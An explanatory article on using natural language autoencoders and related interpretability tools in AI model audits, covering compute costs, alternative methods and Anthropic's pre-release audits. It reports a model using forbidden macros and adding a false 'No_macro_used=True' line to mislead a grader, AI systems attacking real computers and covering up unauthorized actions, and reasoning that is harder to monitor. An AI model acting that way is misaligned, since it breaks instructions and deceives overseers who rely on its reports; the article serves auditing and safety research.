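An NLA's descriptions have to be useful enough to justify the considerable compute they take. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing 50 tokens from one transcript means generating about 25,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out using NLAs to describe every token a model produces during a production training run, though they think SAEs or linear probes might handle that volume. Audits also often involve transcripts too long to describe in full, so the auditor has to choose which parts to read and may choose wrongly.

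Training that uses less compute can provide some of the benefits of round-trip training. Verbalizers finetuned to answer questions had made better activation oracles than an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6, which suggested that round-trip training teaches a general skill at reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared these verbalizers with models prepared by a simpler method called PastLens. A PastLens model receives an activation and learns to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens that came before it. This method doesn't require a reconstructor or reinforcement learning.

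After the same finetuning on questions, oracles that had started with PastLens often did about as well as those that had started as NLAs. On the task about hints in multiple-choice questions, however, the models with the most PastLens training, on two or three million sequences, tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for a good oracle. The remaining advantage of an NLA is that the user doesn't have to think of a question.

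Auditing a model through its single neurons requires no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the finetuning, which a company auditing its own model would normally have. Testing this method and an NLA on the same finetuned models would show whether the NLA's additional training improves the results.

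### NLAs in current audits

Anthropic used NLAs in the audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's output mentioned neither. Anyone reading the script could see the line was false, but the descriptions added a possible motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to check.

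Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use NLAs in later audits to check for unstated evaluation awareness. Karvonen and colleagues looked at how Anthropic used interpretability tools in general in the system cards, or reports, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic applied the tools to questions such as whether a model was reasoning about its grader or had negative emotions that it didn't express. These questions have no known answers, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

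Demand for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

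Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey explains that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. An NLA can suggest what the model was thinking, but investigators then have to corroborate the suggestion. Where investigators can recreate the situation, the CHIVE results favour editing the prompt and rerunning the model to find what in the context drove the decision.
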